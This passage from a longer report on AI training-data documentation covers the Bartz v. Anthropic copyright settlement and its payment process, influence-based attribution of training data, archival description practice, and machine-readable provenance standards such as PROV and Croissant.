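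The lawyers counted works by registration number, which removed most duplicates. A hardback and an e-book under the same registration count as one work, and so do copies of the same book from LibGen and PiLiMi. Counting by ISBN would have produced too high a total, because each edition and format has its own ISBN. Counting by title and author would have missed some works, because an annotated version of a classic, for example, can have its own copyright.

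Some catalogue entries described the wrong book. Users had reported about one error for every 400 LibGen books over several years, which suggests an error rate below 1%, though readers surely didn't report every mistake. To catch the rest, Ben Zhao, an expert for the authors, proposed comparing the text itself:

1. Split a known book into sentences and drop any shorter than ten words.
2. Compute a fingerprint for each remaining sentence.
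3. Do the same for the unknown file and look for matches.
4. If the match is incomplete, check where the matching sentences fall. Matches spread through the whole file suggest the same book, while a cluster suggests a different book that quotes it.

This method works on a slightly edited copy, unlike a fingerprint of the whole file, because most sentences would still match. Anthropic's expert suggested improvements but found no case where the method had identified a book that Anthropic didn't have.

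Finding the book doesn't always show who is entitled to payment. The Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* (2025) explains that some audiobook narrators appeared beside books in the online search tool because the data included audiobook ISBNs. They typically have no claim. A translator may have a claim if paid royalties, but not if paid a single fee. People who contributed a story to an anthology will probably get nothing, because the publisher's registration usually covers only the collection, and a short story rarely has its own ISBN.

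### Claims and payments

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, who took over the case when Alsup retired, gave final approval to the settlement on 20 July 2026. Her *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) sets out the deductions.

| | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Settlement fund | 1,500.0 |
| Lawyers' fees | −101.6 |
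| Lawyers' expenses | −2.6 |
| Reserve for administration and other future costs | −18.2 |
| Awards to the three class representatives | −0.05 |
| Left for owners, before interest | 1,377.5 |

The whole fund comes to $3,109 for each of the 482,460 works. This is close to the court's figure of about $3,000 and to the $3,100 that the authors' lawyer, Justin Nelson, estimated, according to Courthouse News. After deductions, the amount per work is $2,855.

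The final amount per work could be higher because some works were not claimed. By 16 April 2026, the administrator had received claims for 440,490 works, or 91.3% of the total. If all those claims are valid and nobody else shares the money, the payment would be about $3,127 per work, plus interest. An author who splits it equally with a publisher would get half.

Anthropic is paying in four instalments: $300 million after preliminary approval, $300 million after final approval, and $450 million on each of the first two anniversaries of preliminary approval, in September 2026 and September 2027. The first three make up 70% of the total, so owners will first receive about 70% of each award and the rest after Anthropic's last payment, according to the official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement. The administrator sent notices on 13 November 2026 and expected to start paying in the week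 of 23 November. Owners who still disagree about how to split a work's award have to wait for a later round.

Alsup had expected very few disputes over ownership, since authors and publishers do business together and would work things out. The claim form made agreement easier by offering an optional 50–50 split. The *Supplemental Brief in Support of Motion for Preliminary Approval of Class Settlement* (2025), by the authors' lawyers at Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser, says that many contracts for general and university press books already divide infringement money this way. Textbook contracts vary more, so the form offered no standard split for educational works.

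In practice, the splits have caused trouble. Claimants received the proposed allocations in September 2026 and had 30 days to resolve any differences. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) warned that publishers were making incorrect claims on authors' payouts. Powers (2026), in *Anthropic Settlement*, complained that the administrator still listed seven of her books as disputed after she and her publisher had agreed. In October, a textbook authors' association told the court that the process was confusing and faulty and favoured publishers, according to PayAuthors' *Textbook and Academic Authors Association tells the Bartz judge* (2026).

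These complaints come from people with money at stake, and they don't show how many of the 440,490 claimed works were affected. But they concern ownership shares, the one field that no AI developer could have filled in, because the shares depend on private contracts, some of them decades old. Better documentation of training data would not have prevented the disputes.

The rest of the process went better than Anthropic had predicted when it objected that identifying the works and their owners would be unmanageable. The administrator sent notices about 99.98% of the listed works, and for 99.5% of the works at least one notice did not come back as undeliverable. Its estimated expenses were about $15 million, which is 1% of the fund, or $31 per work.

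Very few people had to see the detailed records. The authors' lawyers received the seven million files. The public got a tool for finding matching works by title, author, publisher or ISBN, which is close to the yes-or-no lookup the novelist wanted for Llama. Co-owners who can't agree can send their contracts to a special master, a court-appointed lawyer who must keep them confidential.

### Why a list of websites fails authors

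Developers could publish a list of the websites they collected from much more easily than a list of works, and the EU's template for public summaries asks for a partial list of websites. A list of websites has two serious faults for authors.

An author's work is often on websites she doesn't own. A novelist's own site might contain a biography and a photograph, while the text of her novel is on a pirate library, a fan forum and a page of study notes. If her site isn't on a developer's list of the websites it took training data from, the developer may still have used her book. Anthropic got most of its pirated books through BitTorrent, which copies files from other users' computers instead of from a web page, so those books might not have appeared on such a list.

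The second is that one site can contain the work of many owners. "LibGen" would have been an accurate entry for five million of Anthropic's files, but it would not have shown whom to pay. The same is true of a newspaper site with articles by freelancers, or a platform with a million blogs. Even people who know their work is on the site can't tell whether the developer's crawler reached their page or whether a filter then removed it.

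Full web addresses with collection dates would be better. An owner could look up the pages where she knows her work appears, and the date would show which version the crawler collected. The date also matters for opt-outs. Warso and colleagues explain that EU law allows commercial text and data mining only if the developer had lawful access to the work and the owner had not opted out. An owner who opted out in March therefore needs to know whether the crawler collected her work in February or April. She would still miss copies at addresses she doesn't know, so she also needs a way to search by the work itself.

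### Identifiers for books, music and files

The easiest way to search by work is with a standard number. Each kind of number identifies something slightly different.

| Identifier | What it identifies | Main gap for payment |
|---|---|---|
| ISBN | One edition and format of a book | Several numbers per work; usually none for a story or article |
| ISRC | One sound recording | Doesn't identify the composition |
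| ISWC | One musical composition | Doesn't identify the recording |
| ISCC | The content of a digital file | Doesn't identify the owner |

If fifty singers each record the same song once, the song has one ISWC and each recording has its own ISRC. A developer that trains on one of the recordings may owe money to both the songwriter and the record company, and would need both codes to find them. Music files from the web may include neither code.

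The International Standard Content Code (ISCC) became an international standard in 2024. Unlike the other three, it doesn't need to be assigned, because anyone who has the file can compute the code from its content. Similar files get similar codes, so a slightly edited copy can still be recognisable. This makes the ISCC useful for works that never had a number, such as blog posts and photographs. But a match shows only that two files are alike. To pay someone, the developer still needs a registry that links the code to an owner, and two people could both register the same picture.

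The Works List in *Bartz* succeeded because US books have ISBNs and a public register of copyright claims. Even so, the lawyers needed several databases and some manual checking to compile it. Most web pages have neither an identifying number nor a registration, and European authors don't have to register their work. A scheme that pays only for identified works will therefore favour people with publishers, agents and good paperwork.

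### Paying by influence

A fixed sum treats a book that shaped thousands of answers the same as one that shaped none. Data attribution is the attempt to measure the difference. The basic definition compares two models, one trained on everything and one trained on everything except item i. For an output y, the influence of the item is:

Δᵢ = log p(y | all data) − log p(y | all data except i)

Here p is the probability the model assigns to the output. If removing a novel makes a particular paragraph less likely, Δ is positive and the novel deserves some credit.

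Measuring this directly means training a new model for every item. For the books on the Works List, that would be 482,460 training runs, so researchers use estimates. In 2017, Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted an older statistical tool, the influence function, to modern machine learning:

Δᵢ ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(y)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ)

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text, and n is the number of training items. Each gradient ∇L lists how the loss on one text would change with a small change to each model parameter. H describes how the loss curves as the parameters change together. Roughly, an item gets a high score if learning from it would also have made the output more likely.

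The formula needs only one trained model, but it still requires a lot of computing resources. For a model with 7 billion parameters, one gradient takes 14 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Storing one for each book on the Works List would take about 6.8 petabytes, and H would have 49 billion billion entries. Practical methods compress the gradients and replace H with something much simpler, which makes the scores less accurate. The formula also assumes that training continued until no small change to the parameters would lower the loss, but developers usually stop training large models before then.

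Even with better computing, scoring each work by the effect of removing it can undervalue duplicates. Suppose two websites carry the same recipe and a model repeats it. If either page is removed, the model still learns the recipe from the other, so each page scores about zero, even though removing both would change the answer. One remedy, the Shapley value, averages an item's effect over every possible combination of the other items. The number of combinations grows quickly and passes a million with only twenty items.

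A second training run could also rank the books differently by chance. Changing only the random seed noticeably changed the bias scores that Yahia and colleagues measured, and the effect of one book among millions would usually be far smaller. Searching for matching text, as OLMoTrace does, is no substitute, because a match doesn't prove influence.

*DATE-LM*, a 2025 benchmark of attribution methods for language models, found that no method was best at every task and that simpler techniques were sometimes competitive. These methods may be good enough for a researcher looking for training examples worth reading, who can ignore the bad suggestions, but someone using them to divide royalties has to defend every score.

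Some licences already use attribution. STIM, the Swedish society for songwriters and music publishers, launched an AI licence in September 2025 that requires developers to use attribution software. Attribution is easier for a licensed catalogue than for the open web, because the software has a known set of candidate songs and the society already knows whom to pay. No published document could settle a dispute over a score, so a songwriter who disputed one would still need an auditor with access to the model, the training data and the output.

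The *Bartz* settlement does not rule out payment by influence. The authors gave up their claims about Anthropic's past copying but kept their claims about what its models produce. Objectors asked for new licensing schemes and for Anthropic to credit sources in its models' answers, but Martínez-Olguín held that these requests went beyond the settlement.

### Proposals for listing works

Before the EU settled on its template, Bensamoun and Ferreira (2024) argued for detailed public lists in *Report Task Force on the implementation of the European regulation*, which advised the French government's council on literary and artistic property. They proposed asking for more detail where the legal risk is greater. Developers would only need to give a general description of works in the public domain or under a free licence. For web content, they would publish addresses and collection dates. For other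 datasets, they would give the legal basis for collecting the material and any unique identifiers, such as ISBNs. The summary would also include a contact for rightsholders and mention any commercial agreements.

Developers object that listing what is in their training data would expose trade secrets. Bensamoun and Ferreira propose that developers disclose what the data contains but keep secret how they processed it. A copyright owner needs to know that her work may be in the data, but not how the developer filtered it or divided it into tokens.

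They acknowledge that under this compromise, without the filtering record, the list will include works that the developer collected but never used for training. For Olmo 3, a list of collected web pages would be about twenty-five times as long as a list of pages in the cleaned pool. Whether that is a fault depends on what triggers payment. For a claim about unlawful copying, as in *Bartz*, the longer list is the right one. Under a licence that charges for training, the developer would be billed for works that a filter had removed, and would have to prove case by case that they were removed.

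The European Parliament went further in a non-binding resolution in March 2026, calling for itemised lists of the protected works used in training. Such a list would suit a fixed payment per work, but a developer could list only the works it can identify.

In the US, the Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act, a 2024 bill, would have required developers to send the Copyright Office a sufficiently detailed summary of the copyrighted works in their training data. How much documentation developers needed would have depended on what "sufficiently detailed" meant. The narrower TRAIN Act, first introduced the same year, would let a copyright owner who believes in good faith that a developer used her work obtain a subpoena for records that identify the work. The developer would not have to publish anything, but it would need records good enough to search for a single work.

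Developers also argue that they can't reasonably keep track of individual works. Alsup's order contains some evidence against this, at least for books. Anthropic used ISBNs, fingerprints and other catalogue data for its own purposes:

- to find duplicates, which made models memorise text and perform worse
- to study which categories of book improved a model
- to remove particular collections when other parties asked
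- to stop models from reproducing protected text
- to buy legal copies without buying any book twice

An Anthropic employee swore that the company had never relied on LibGen's catalogue to identify specific books in that dataset, and because the case settled, no jury had to decide the matter. Even so, a company that tracks its books well enough to avoid buying duplicates can probably list the books it has.

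The objection is much stronger for the open web. A developer can automatically record a page's address, date and fingerprint, but it can't know whether the person who posted a poem wrote it. Requiring the developer to name every owner would mostly produce blanks and guesses. A more realistic rule would require the developer to record what it collected and let owners search those records using their own text. Zhao's sentence-matching method could run these searches for any text long enough to contain several distinctive sentences, but poets and photographers would need a different method.

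## How archives decide how finely to describe a collection

A developer's record of what it collected can run to billions of rows, too many for anyone to describe one by one. Archivists have the same problem with paper. In *Optimum Access?* (Prom, 2010), a study of 61 American college and university archives, the average archive held 11,311 cubic feet of material and took in another 344 each year. A cubic foot is roughly 2,000 sheets, so at a minute per sheet, one person would need about 190 years to describe everything. A full-time worker in the larger archives typically arranged and described about 67 cubic feet a year. At that rate, the average archive needed five such workers to keep up with new arrivals, and most had growing backlogs.

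Archivists used to write calendars, which summarise every document in a collection. Collections became too large for this, and few archives have kept it up in the past half-century, according to *MPLP* (Greene, 2010). Archivists now mostly describe groups of records, and describe single documents only when they have a reason to.

### The whole before the parts

The best-known rules for archival description are in the International Council on Archives' *ISAD(G)* (2000). The broadest level is the fonds, a French term for all the records that one person, family or organisation built up through its activities. A fonds contains series, which are groups of records from the same activity or filing system. A series contains files, such as a folder on one transaction, and a file contains items, such as a letter or a photograph. Archivists can add levels in between.

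Four rules govern the descriptions:

1. Describe the whole first, then the parts.
2. At each level, give only the information that belongs there. A description of the fonds should not go into the contents of one file.
3. Link each description to the one above it, and state its level.
4. Give shared information once, at the highest level where it applies, and do not repeat it lower down.

York University in Canada holds the papers of the artist Helen Lucas. They include a series of production records for *The Christmas Birthday Story*, which also has its own entry as an item. Lucas's biography is in the description of the whole fonds, so the archivists don't have to repeat it for every drawing and letter.

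ISAD(G) has 26 elements of description, but the International Council on Archives considers only six essential for exchanging descriptions between countries: reference code, title, creator, dates, extent and level of description. Archivists don't have to describe every level of a collection. About 75% of the archives in Prom's sample usually or always listed folders for modern collections, while 10% listed items.

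The levels are based on the principle of provenance, under which archivists keep one creator's records together, apart from other records, and preserve the order in which the creator kept them. An unsigned memo in a minister's private file is evidence that the minister had it. If an archivist moves the memo to a general collection on the same subject, that evidence is lost unless somebody wrote down where the memo came from.

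The International Council on Archives' *Records in Contexts Conceptual Model* (2023) replaces the single hierarchy with a network. Critics had argued that the older approach favoured whoever accumulated the records and obscured other people who wrote them, used them or appeared in them. The new model links separate entries for records, sets of records, people and activities, so a record can belong to several sets. It formally replaces ISAD(G) and three related standards, but the council expected hierarchies to remain the usual method for the near future, partly because they are cheaper. The council later announced a draft of practical guidance in *EGAD publishes RiC Application Guidelines (RiC-AG) version 0.1*.

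Records in Contexts also distinguishes a summary of a set from a fact that all its members share. If a set contains letters from 1990 to 2010, that range is a summary and doesn't give the date of any particular letter. If every letter in the set concerns the same court case, that fact is true of each one. Many descriptions of training data blur this distinction. For example, "includes licensed material" is a summary, so a novelist can't use it to find out whether the developer had a licence for her book.

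### More product, less process

ISAD(G) lets archivists decide how finely to describe a collection. Mark Greene and Dennis Meissner argued in *More Product, Less Process* (2005) that many archivists were doing far too much detailed work while other collections sat unavailable in storage. They reviewed earlier studies and grant applications and surveyed archivists and users. The hundred archives they surveyed still routinely spent time on single documents, for instance by removing paper clips and photocopying newspaper cuttings.

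Greene and Meissner found that a full-time worker processed about 50 to 150 cubic feet a year. On average, the archivists they surveyed considered 14 hours per cubic foot reasonable for twentieth-century material. Two-thirds said they would not change their methods even if they knew researchers would accept less thorough work in return for access to more collections. Greene and Meissner recommended about four hours per cubic foot, or 400 cubic feet a year. They proposed that archivists write brief descriptions of whole collections and series, and do more only where a collection justified it.

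The approach spread quickly. *Getting more for less* (2006) reports that the University of Montana reduced its processing time and backlog. Other archives that published results averaged about eight hours per cubic foot, twice the recommended time but much faster than traditional methods. Van Ness (2010) noted that discussion at professional meetings was mostly praise and that criticism appeared mainly on blogs and email lists.

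Prom used Greene and Meissner's own data to test an assumption in the article, that detailed work causes backlogs. If it does, archives that do more of it should process material more slowly. But across 43 archives, the correlation between the use of 35 intensive techniques and processing speed was only −0.2, which was not statistically significant and accounted for about 4% of the variation. Prom concluded that many archives had wider management problems. That may be right, but with so few archives, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.47 to 0.11. The archives also differed greatly in staffing and in the state of their collections, which could hide a real effect.

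Estimates for planning work within a single archive show a much clearer difference. In the Association of Research Libraries survey *Processing Decisions for Manuscripts & Archives*, one library allowed 40 hours per linear foot of shelving for item-level description and 10 hours for papers without organisational problems. The survey also quotes a library that allowed about four hours for folder-level work on large, fairly uniform collections.

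### What thin descriptions cost the reader

Greene later acknowledged that the 2005 article had little evidence on whether users would accept the trade-off and none that reference staff could cope. He then reported a 2008 survey by the American Heritage Center in Wyoming, where he worked. It received 600 responses, mostly from academics and graduate students. Among those who answered the relevant question, 52% would be happy with less detailed inventories if more collections became available, 20% would not, and the rest were neutral. Support for less organised collections was weaker, with 43% in favour and 26% against.

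These answers are useful but limited, because respondents judged the trade-off in general. Someone looking for one letter might judge it differently after finding only a box labelled "correspondence". The survey also couldn't measure how many researchers missed a relevant collection because its description was too thin for them to recognise it.

The center published a short catalogue record for every collection, including unprocessed ones, and distant researchers began asking about collections they had not known existed. The records didn't contain enough information for reference staff to answer their questions, so the center began writing more detailed descriptions on request. Reference staff or students listed the contents of small collections, and a supervised student made box or folder lists for larger ones. Most requests took less than a month, and the collections people asked about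 moved to the front of the queue for full processing.

Description on request suits archives because use is uneven. Greene cites a study of one archive in which 20% of the collections accounted for 80% of the use. An archivist who described everything in detail would spend most of their time on material that few people wanted.

### A training corpus at four levels

A developer could apply the same rules to training data. Suppose Alder's developer has collected 15 billion documents from 500 sources, in 5,000 crawls and deliveries.

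| Level | Archival counterpart | Example | Information recorded here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Fonds | All of Alder's pretraining text | Who assembled it, why, when, and its total size |
| Source | Series | Common Crawl | Who collected the material and how they chose it |
| Crawl or delivery | File | The web crawl of January 2025 | Dates, terms of use, filter version, documents before and after filtering |
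| Document | Item | One web page | Address, time of collection, fingerprint |

People would write the entries for sources and deliveries. Software can record the document fields during collection, and those fields make up most of a manifest.

Source lists usually leave out the third level. This level matters because two crawls from the same source can contain very different numbers of test questions, as Xu and colleagues found.

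The rule against repetition saves a lot of space. If the legal basis for using a document takes 300 bytes to state, repeating it for all 15 billion documents takes 4.5 terabytes, while stating it once per delivery takes 1.5 megabytes. The rule also makes errors easier to correct, because the developer only has to change one entry when a licence expires or turns out to be invalid.

One description can cover a million documents if the relevant facts are the same for all of them. Suppose a news agency delivers a million articles under a single contract. A single entry can record their supplier, licence, delivery date and permitted uses. If 3,000 of the articles are by freelancers whose contracts didn't let the agency license them for AI training, the entry is wrong for those articles. The developer can fix this by attaching a list of the 3,000 exceptions to the general entry, without writing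 a separate licence record for every article.

A delivery of 20,000 transcripts from a health helpline needs a more detailed description. Some callers may have agreed to research use and others only to recordings for staff training. Software may have removed names but left an address or an unusual diagnosis. The description "Anonymised call transcripts, 20,000 documents" would hide both problems. The developer should split the delivery by the consent callers gave, then have someone check each transcript for identifying details. At a minute each, that would take 333 hours, or about two months of one person's time.

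A developer can therefore stop adding detail at the highest level where the answer to a reader's question is the same for every document below it. It can often record a licence once for a whole delivery, and may be able to record a filter's rules once for each source or crawl. It has to record the presence of test questions or a particular novel document by document, because other documents in the same crawl may contain neither.

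Deduplication is hard to record in a strict hierarchy. If 40 websites carry the same news story, the developer may keep one copy and record one address. An owner who searches the manifest for any of the other 39 addresses will find nothing, even though the model trained on her text. In a network like the one Records in Contexts describes, the remaining copy could link to all 40 addresses and to the crawls that found them. Links could also record a synthetic document's lineage. Software formats for recording such links already exist.

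### The cost in working hours

Taking a working year as 2,000 hours, the cost of having people write the descriptions depends almost entirely on the level:

| What people describe | Number | Time for each | Total hours | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 15 billion | 1 minute | 250 million | 125,000 |
| The largest websites | 100,000 | 10 minutes | 16,667 | 8.3 |
| Crawls and deliveries | 5,000 | 30 minutes | 2,500 | 1.25 |
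| Sources | 500 | 4 hours | 2,000 | 1 |

At $50 an hour, describing every document would cost $12.5 billion, while describing the sources would cost $100,000. The three cheaper jobs together would cost about $1.1 million, which is small compared with the cost of training a leading model.

Four hours per source is only a guess, and some sources would take much longer. A dataset assembled from fifty others might have fifty licences to trace, some of them missing. But even at 40 hours per source, the total would be ten person-years. A developer's staff can't describe every document by hand, but they can describe the sources and deliveries with modest effort, and software can record the basic facts about each document. The number of documents therefore doesn't justify publishing a summary that names no sources.

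The work is also easier if the developer does it as the data arrives. An employee who has just signed a contract with a supplier knows its terms, while someone reconstructing the same facts three years later may have to find the contract first. Greene similarly recommends that archivists assess paper records in the creator's home or office, where they can more easily see how files relate and can ask people about them.

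### What archives do differently

In *Lessons from Archives*, Jo and Gebru proposed archives as a model for data collection in machine learning. Archives have mission statements, codes of ethics and trained staff who decide what to acquire, whereas machine-learning researchers often take whatever is easy to get. Jo and Gebru drew lessons about consent, inclusivity, power, transparency, and ethics and privacy. They wanted data collection to become a specialism within machine learning, with its own institutions and procedures. They also suggested that organisations share the cost through consortia, as libraries do, and that communities help collect material about themselves.

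Meera Desai and colleagues extended the comparison to language models in *An archival perspective on pretraining data* (2024). They treated large text collections as informal archives and argued that decisions about what to include are unavoidably value judgements. Both papers help more with deciding what to collect, and recording why, than with deciding how finely to describe it. ISAD(G) gives some guidance on that, but a training corpus differs from an archive in ways that affect how much detail is enough.

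Under ISAD(G)'s definitions, a web crawl is an artificial collection rather than a fonds, because somebody gathered the documents for a common characteristic, without regard to where they came from. The council allows archivists to describe artificial collections under the same rules, but the descriptions convey less. Readers can narrow down who wrote a letter and why if they know it comes from the Lucas papers, but they learn almost nothing about a page's author or purpose from knowing it comes from Common Crawl. A developer's source-level entries will therefore be less informative than an archivist's series-level entries, even if the developer takes just as much care.

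A more serious difference is that researchers can usually ask to see an archive's boxes, while the public can't open most developers' training data. A folder labelled "Correspondence, 1948–1955" is adequate because the researcher can open it and read the letters. Outsiders usually have only the description of the training data. Greene's evidence that researchers accept less detail comes from people who could expect to read the material afterwards. It supports thin descriptions of open corpora such as Olmo 3's, or for auditors with access to the content, but it is weak evidence that a thin public summary of a closed corpus is enough.

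Archives also keep what they describe. They select records to preserve, although they also reject and destroy a great deal of material, and ISAD(G) has an element for recording what an archive has destroyed or plans to destroy. Greene wants archivists to be selectors rather than collectors. Developers usually collect first and filter afterwards, and may then delete both the rejected documents and the finished corpus.

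A developer that deletes its data takes a risk if it copies the American Heritage Center and waits for requests before adding detail. The center could send a student back to the box, but a developer that has deleted the January crawl can't go back to find out which pages had opted out or what its filter removed. Before deleting the text, the developer should record everything about each document that it could not reconstruct: the address, the time of collection, any opt-out signal, the fingerprint, and any filter that removed the document. It can put off recording topic and language only if it keeps the text.

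### Descriptions written by machines

The estimate of 125,000 person-years is for descriptions written by people, and archivists have also looked for ways to avoid that work. *All Text Considered* proposes scanning whole boxes, converting the images to text automatically and letting researchers search the result. Nobody would correct the text, because correction takes too much work. Researchers could find individual pages that nobody had described, but a search would miss any name the software had misread.

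Developers can describe individual items more easily than archives can, because most training text is already digital. Many also have software label every document. Ettinger and colleagues, for instance, needed a topic and a quality score for each of Olmo 3's web pages to sort them into 480 groups. A developer could keep such labels as a rough item-level description, and a language model could add a sentence about each document's contents.

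Unlike an address or a fingerprint, these labels are inferences, and some will be wrong. An error rate of 1% would mean 150 million wrong labels among 15 billion documents. People could estimate that rate to within about 0.2 percentage points by checking 10,000 random documents, which would take only 167 hours at a minute each.

A label can be nearly useless even when the overall error rate is low. For example, the classifier that Deas and colleagues checked was usually wrong when it was most confident that a document was in African American English, but it assigned that label so rarely that these mistakes would hardly change the error rate for the whole corpus. A developer should therefore check a separate sample for each label that matters. With 400 documents per label, the margin of error is at most 5 points, and checking 50 labels would take about 333 hours.

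Once people have measured a classifier's mistakes, they can correct its totals. Suppose it labels a share m of the corpus as medical. If it catches a share r of the medical documents and wrongly labels a share f of the others, the true share is:

p = (m − f) / (r − f)

If the classifier labels 3% of all documents as medical, and it correctly labels 90% of medical documents but mislabels 1% of the rest, the true share is (0.03 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01), or about 2.2%. If it mislabels 1.5% of the rest, the true share is only 1.7%, so a small error in measuring f, the false positive rate, changes the estimate a lot. For a group that makes up 0.1% of the corpus, the correction would be almost worthless unless f was far smaller.

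The correction also doesn't make the label reliable for individual documents. It could help someone studying how much medical text the corpus contains, but the developer would have to search the text itself to tell a patient whether her own records were there.

Readers also need to know what produced a label. ISAD(G) has a section for recording who prepared a description, when, and under which rules. Records in Contexts counts mechanisms, as well as people and groups, as agents that can act on records. A developer could use the same fields to record a classifier's name and version, the date it ran, and its measured error rates. If the developer later replaced the classifier, readers could tell which labels came from the old one.

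Naming the classifier matters most when the developer also used it to filter the data. CLD2, for example, mistook some English pages linked to Eastern Asia for pages in other languages. If a developer used CLD2 both to discard non-English pages and to describe what was discarded, the record would list those English pages as foreign-language text, and the filter would appear to have worked perfectly. Someone would have to read a sample of the discarded pages, or run a different detector on them, to find the mistake.

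## Keeping machine-readable records of origin and processing

The four oversight purposes need many of the same facts. A collection date can rule out contamination, and it can also show whether an author had opted out in time. Safety auditors and people who study bias both want the filter logs. A developer can therefore keep one internal record for every purpose and decide later which parts each reader may see. Its software should write the record while it handles the data:

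1. When a document arrives, store its address, the time, the supplier and the terms that applied, including any opt-out signal.
2. Compute a fingerprint of the file as it arrived and another of the text extracted from it. The two will differ, because extraction strips out menus and adverts.
3. Log each filter's version, threshold, score and decision for every document, including those it removes.
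4. For each training stage, save the weight of each source, the number of times the mix repeats each document, and the seed that fixes their order.
5. Link each AI-generated document to the model version, prompt and settings that produced it, to any source text in the prompt, and to any model that rated or selected it.
6. For human ratings, keep the instructions and a code number for each rater.
7. Freeze a copy of the record for each released model, because the corpus will keep changing.

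### Facts that disappear

A developer that keeps the text can still add some facts later, but not facts about the outside world on the day of collection.

Website terms are the clearest case of information that can be hard to recover later. Many sites have a file called robots.txt that tells crawlers which pages they may visit. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers who audit AI datasets, studied 14,000 web domains for *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre and colleagues, 2024). Within about a year, new robots.txt restrictions closed off roughly 5% of the text in C4, a dataset of web text used to train language models, and more than 28% of the text from its most actively maintained sources. A developer that crawled a site in early 2023 and checked its robots.txt in 2024 could easily be wrong about what the site allowed at the time of the crawl. Web archives keep some old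 copies, but not of every site on every date.

The developer should save the terms of service as well. By that measure 45% of C4 was restricted, so the two signals often disagree.

Prompts are just as easy to lose. If a developer records only that a document is synthetic, nobody can recover the prompt from the text, and the company that ran the generating model may have withdrawn the model. Developers cannot recompute unrecorded filter scores if they replace the classifier without keeping the old version, and they cannot reconstruct the training order if they lose the seed.

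Records of consent can be the most damaging ones to lose. The US Federal Trade Commission found that Everalbum had deceived users when it trained a facial recognition tool on photos they had uploaded to its app. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the commission ordered Everalbum to delete its algorithms partly because the company could not show where it had obtained valid consent.

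### One short story in the PROV model

PROV is a general standard for linking facts like these. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) adopted it in April 2013. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) sets out its data model, whose three basic parts are entities, activities and agents. An entity is "a physical, digital, conceptual, or other kind of thing with some ...", a definition quoted in the documentation for prov, a Python library that implements the standard. An activity occurs over a period of time and acts on or with entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity.

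Suppose a novelist posts a short story on her website, and Alder's crawler collects it on 4 February.

| Activity | Entities used | Entity produced | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawl | The web page | A raw file | Alder's crawler |
| Text extraction | The raw file | Plain text of 5,200 words | Extraction program, version 3 |
| Deduplication | The text and two copies from other sites | One text linked to three addresses | Matching program |
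| Quality filter | The remaining text | A score of 0.81 and a decision to keep it | Classifier, version 7, and the engineer who set the threshold at 0.60 |
| Mixing | The text and its source's weight | Two places in the training order | Mixing program |
| Batching | The text and other documents | Batch 41,207, the data for one training step | Training program |

PROV has standard names for the links between files, processing steps and programs. For example, when a program extracts plain text from a raw file, the plain text *wasGeneratedBy* the extraction and *wasDerivedFrom* the raw file. The extraction *used* the raw file and *wasAssociatedWith* the program.

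An auditor who starts from batch 41,207 can follow the links back to the web page and its date. Answering the novelist's request would mean following them in the other direction, from her page to its two places in the training order and to any synthetic summary that another model wrote from her story. The links show where the text went but not what the model learned from it.

The definition says an entity has "fixed aspects", so a revised story is a new entity. If the novelist revises hers in March and the crawler collects it again, the new version has its own fingerprint and terms. A record with one entry per web address would mix up the two versions.

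Writing out every link in full for every document would waste storage. With 20 links per document at 150 bytes each, 15 billion documents would need 45 terabytes. The quality filter ran once over the whole corpus, so its version and threshold need only one entry, which each document's row can point to. Archivists follow the same rule of not repeating shared information.

### Formats for describing datasets

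PROV has no ready-made field for a licence, a consent form or a prompt, but several newer formats do. The table compares four of them and gives the main use of each fact.

| Fact | Main use | Croissant 1.1 | Data Provenance Standards 1.0.0 | SPDX 3.0.1 dataset profile | C2PA 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin and date | Payment, benchmark checks | Down to a single value | Per dataset | Per dataset | Per media file |
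| Licence or consent | Payment | Yes | Yes | Two licence fields | Separate add-on |
| Fingerprint | Payment, finding known illegal images | Per file | No | Per dataset | Per file or folder |
| Filtering | Bias, dangerous capabilities | As a PROV activity | General method only | General description | Edits to a file |
| Generating model | Dangerous capabilities | As a PROV agent | General method only | As a link | Model, prompt and settings |
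| Raters | Bias | Per label | No | No | No |

None of them is designed to hold the mixing weights, which belong to a training run rather than a dataset. A developer would have to add its own fields for the weights.

Croissant comes closest to what the seven steps need. The *Croissant Format Specification* (2026), published by MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium, recommends PROV for recording origins. One example attributes a file to a dated web crawl by Common Crawl. Another records who labeled each image, including their age and gender. Those details would help someone investigating bias, but a privacy lawyer would want them kept out of a public file.

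MLCommons (2026) reports that 700,000 datasets have Croissant metadata, and that the dataset sites Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML build it into their pages. Croissant's documented use for AI datasets is far wider than that of any of the other three standards. But this is little evidence that the datasets' provenance is recorded. Nearly all of those records must have been made without Croissant's provenance features, because the figure comes from the announcement of version 1.1, which introduced them. A hosting site can also generate the metadata from a dataset's existing documentation, which carries over any mistakes.

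The specification's opening example shows that a field can be filled in incorrectly. It has two values in the field for SHA-256, a common type of fingerprint, and both are 32 characters long. A SHA-256 fingerprint written in hexadecimal has 64 characters.

The Data & Trust Alliance, a consortium of large companies, wrote its Data Provenance Standards mainly for businesses that buy or share data. OASIS's *Naming for DP Model and Specification* (2025) lists fields for the issuer, the place of origin, the generation method, consents, the licence, the intended purpose, and where a buyer may store or process the data. IBM tested a draft and objected to a field for whether the data was anonymised, because a correct answer depends on several legal definitions. According to IBM's *Optimizing data governance with the Data & Trust Alliance Data Provenance Standards* (2024), the company recommended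 a field for the name of the privacy tool instead. That would have helped with the helpline transcripts, which were labelled "anonymised" but contained addresses and unusual diagnoses.

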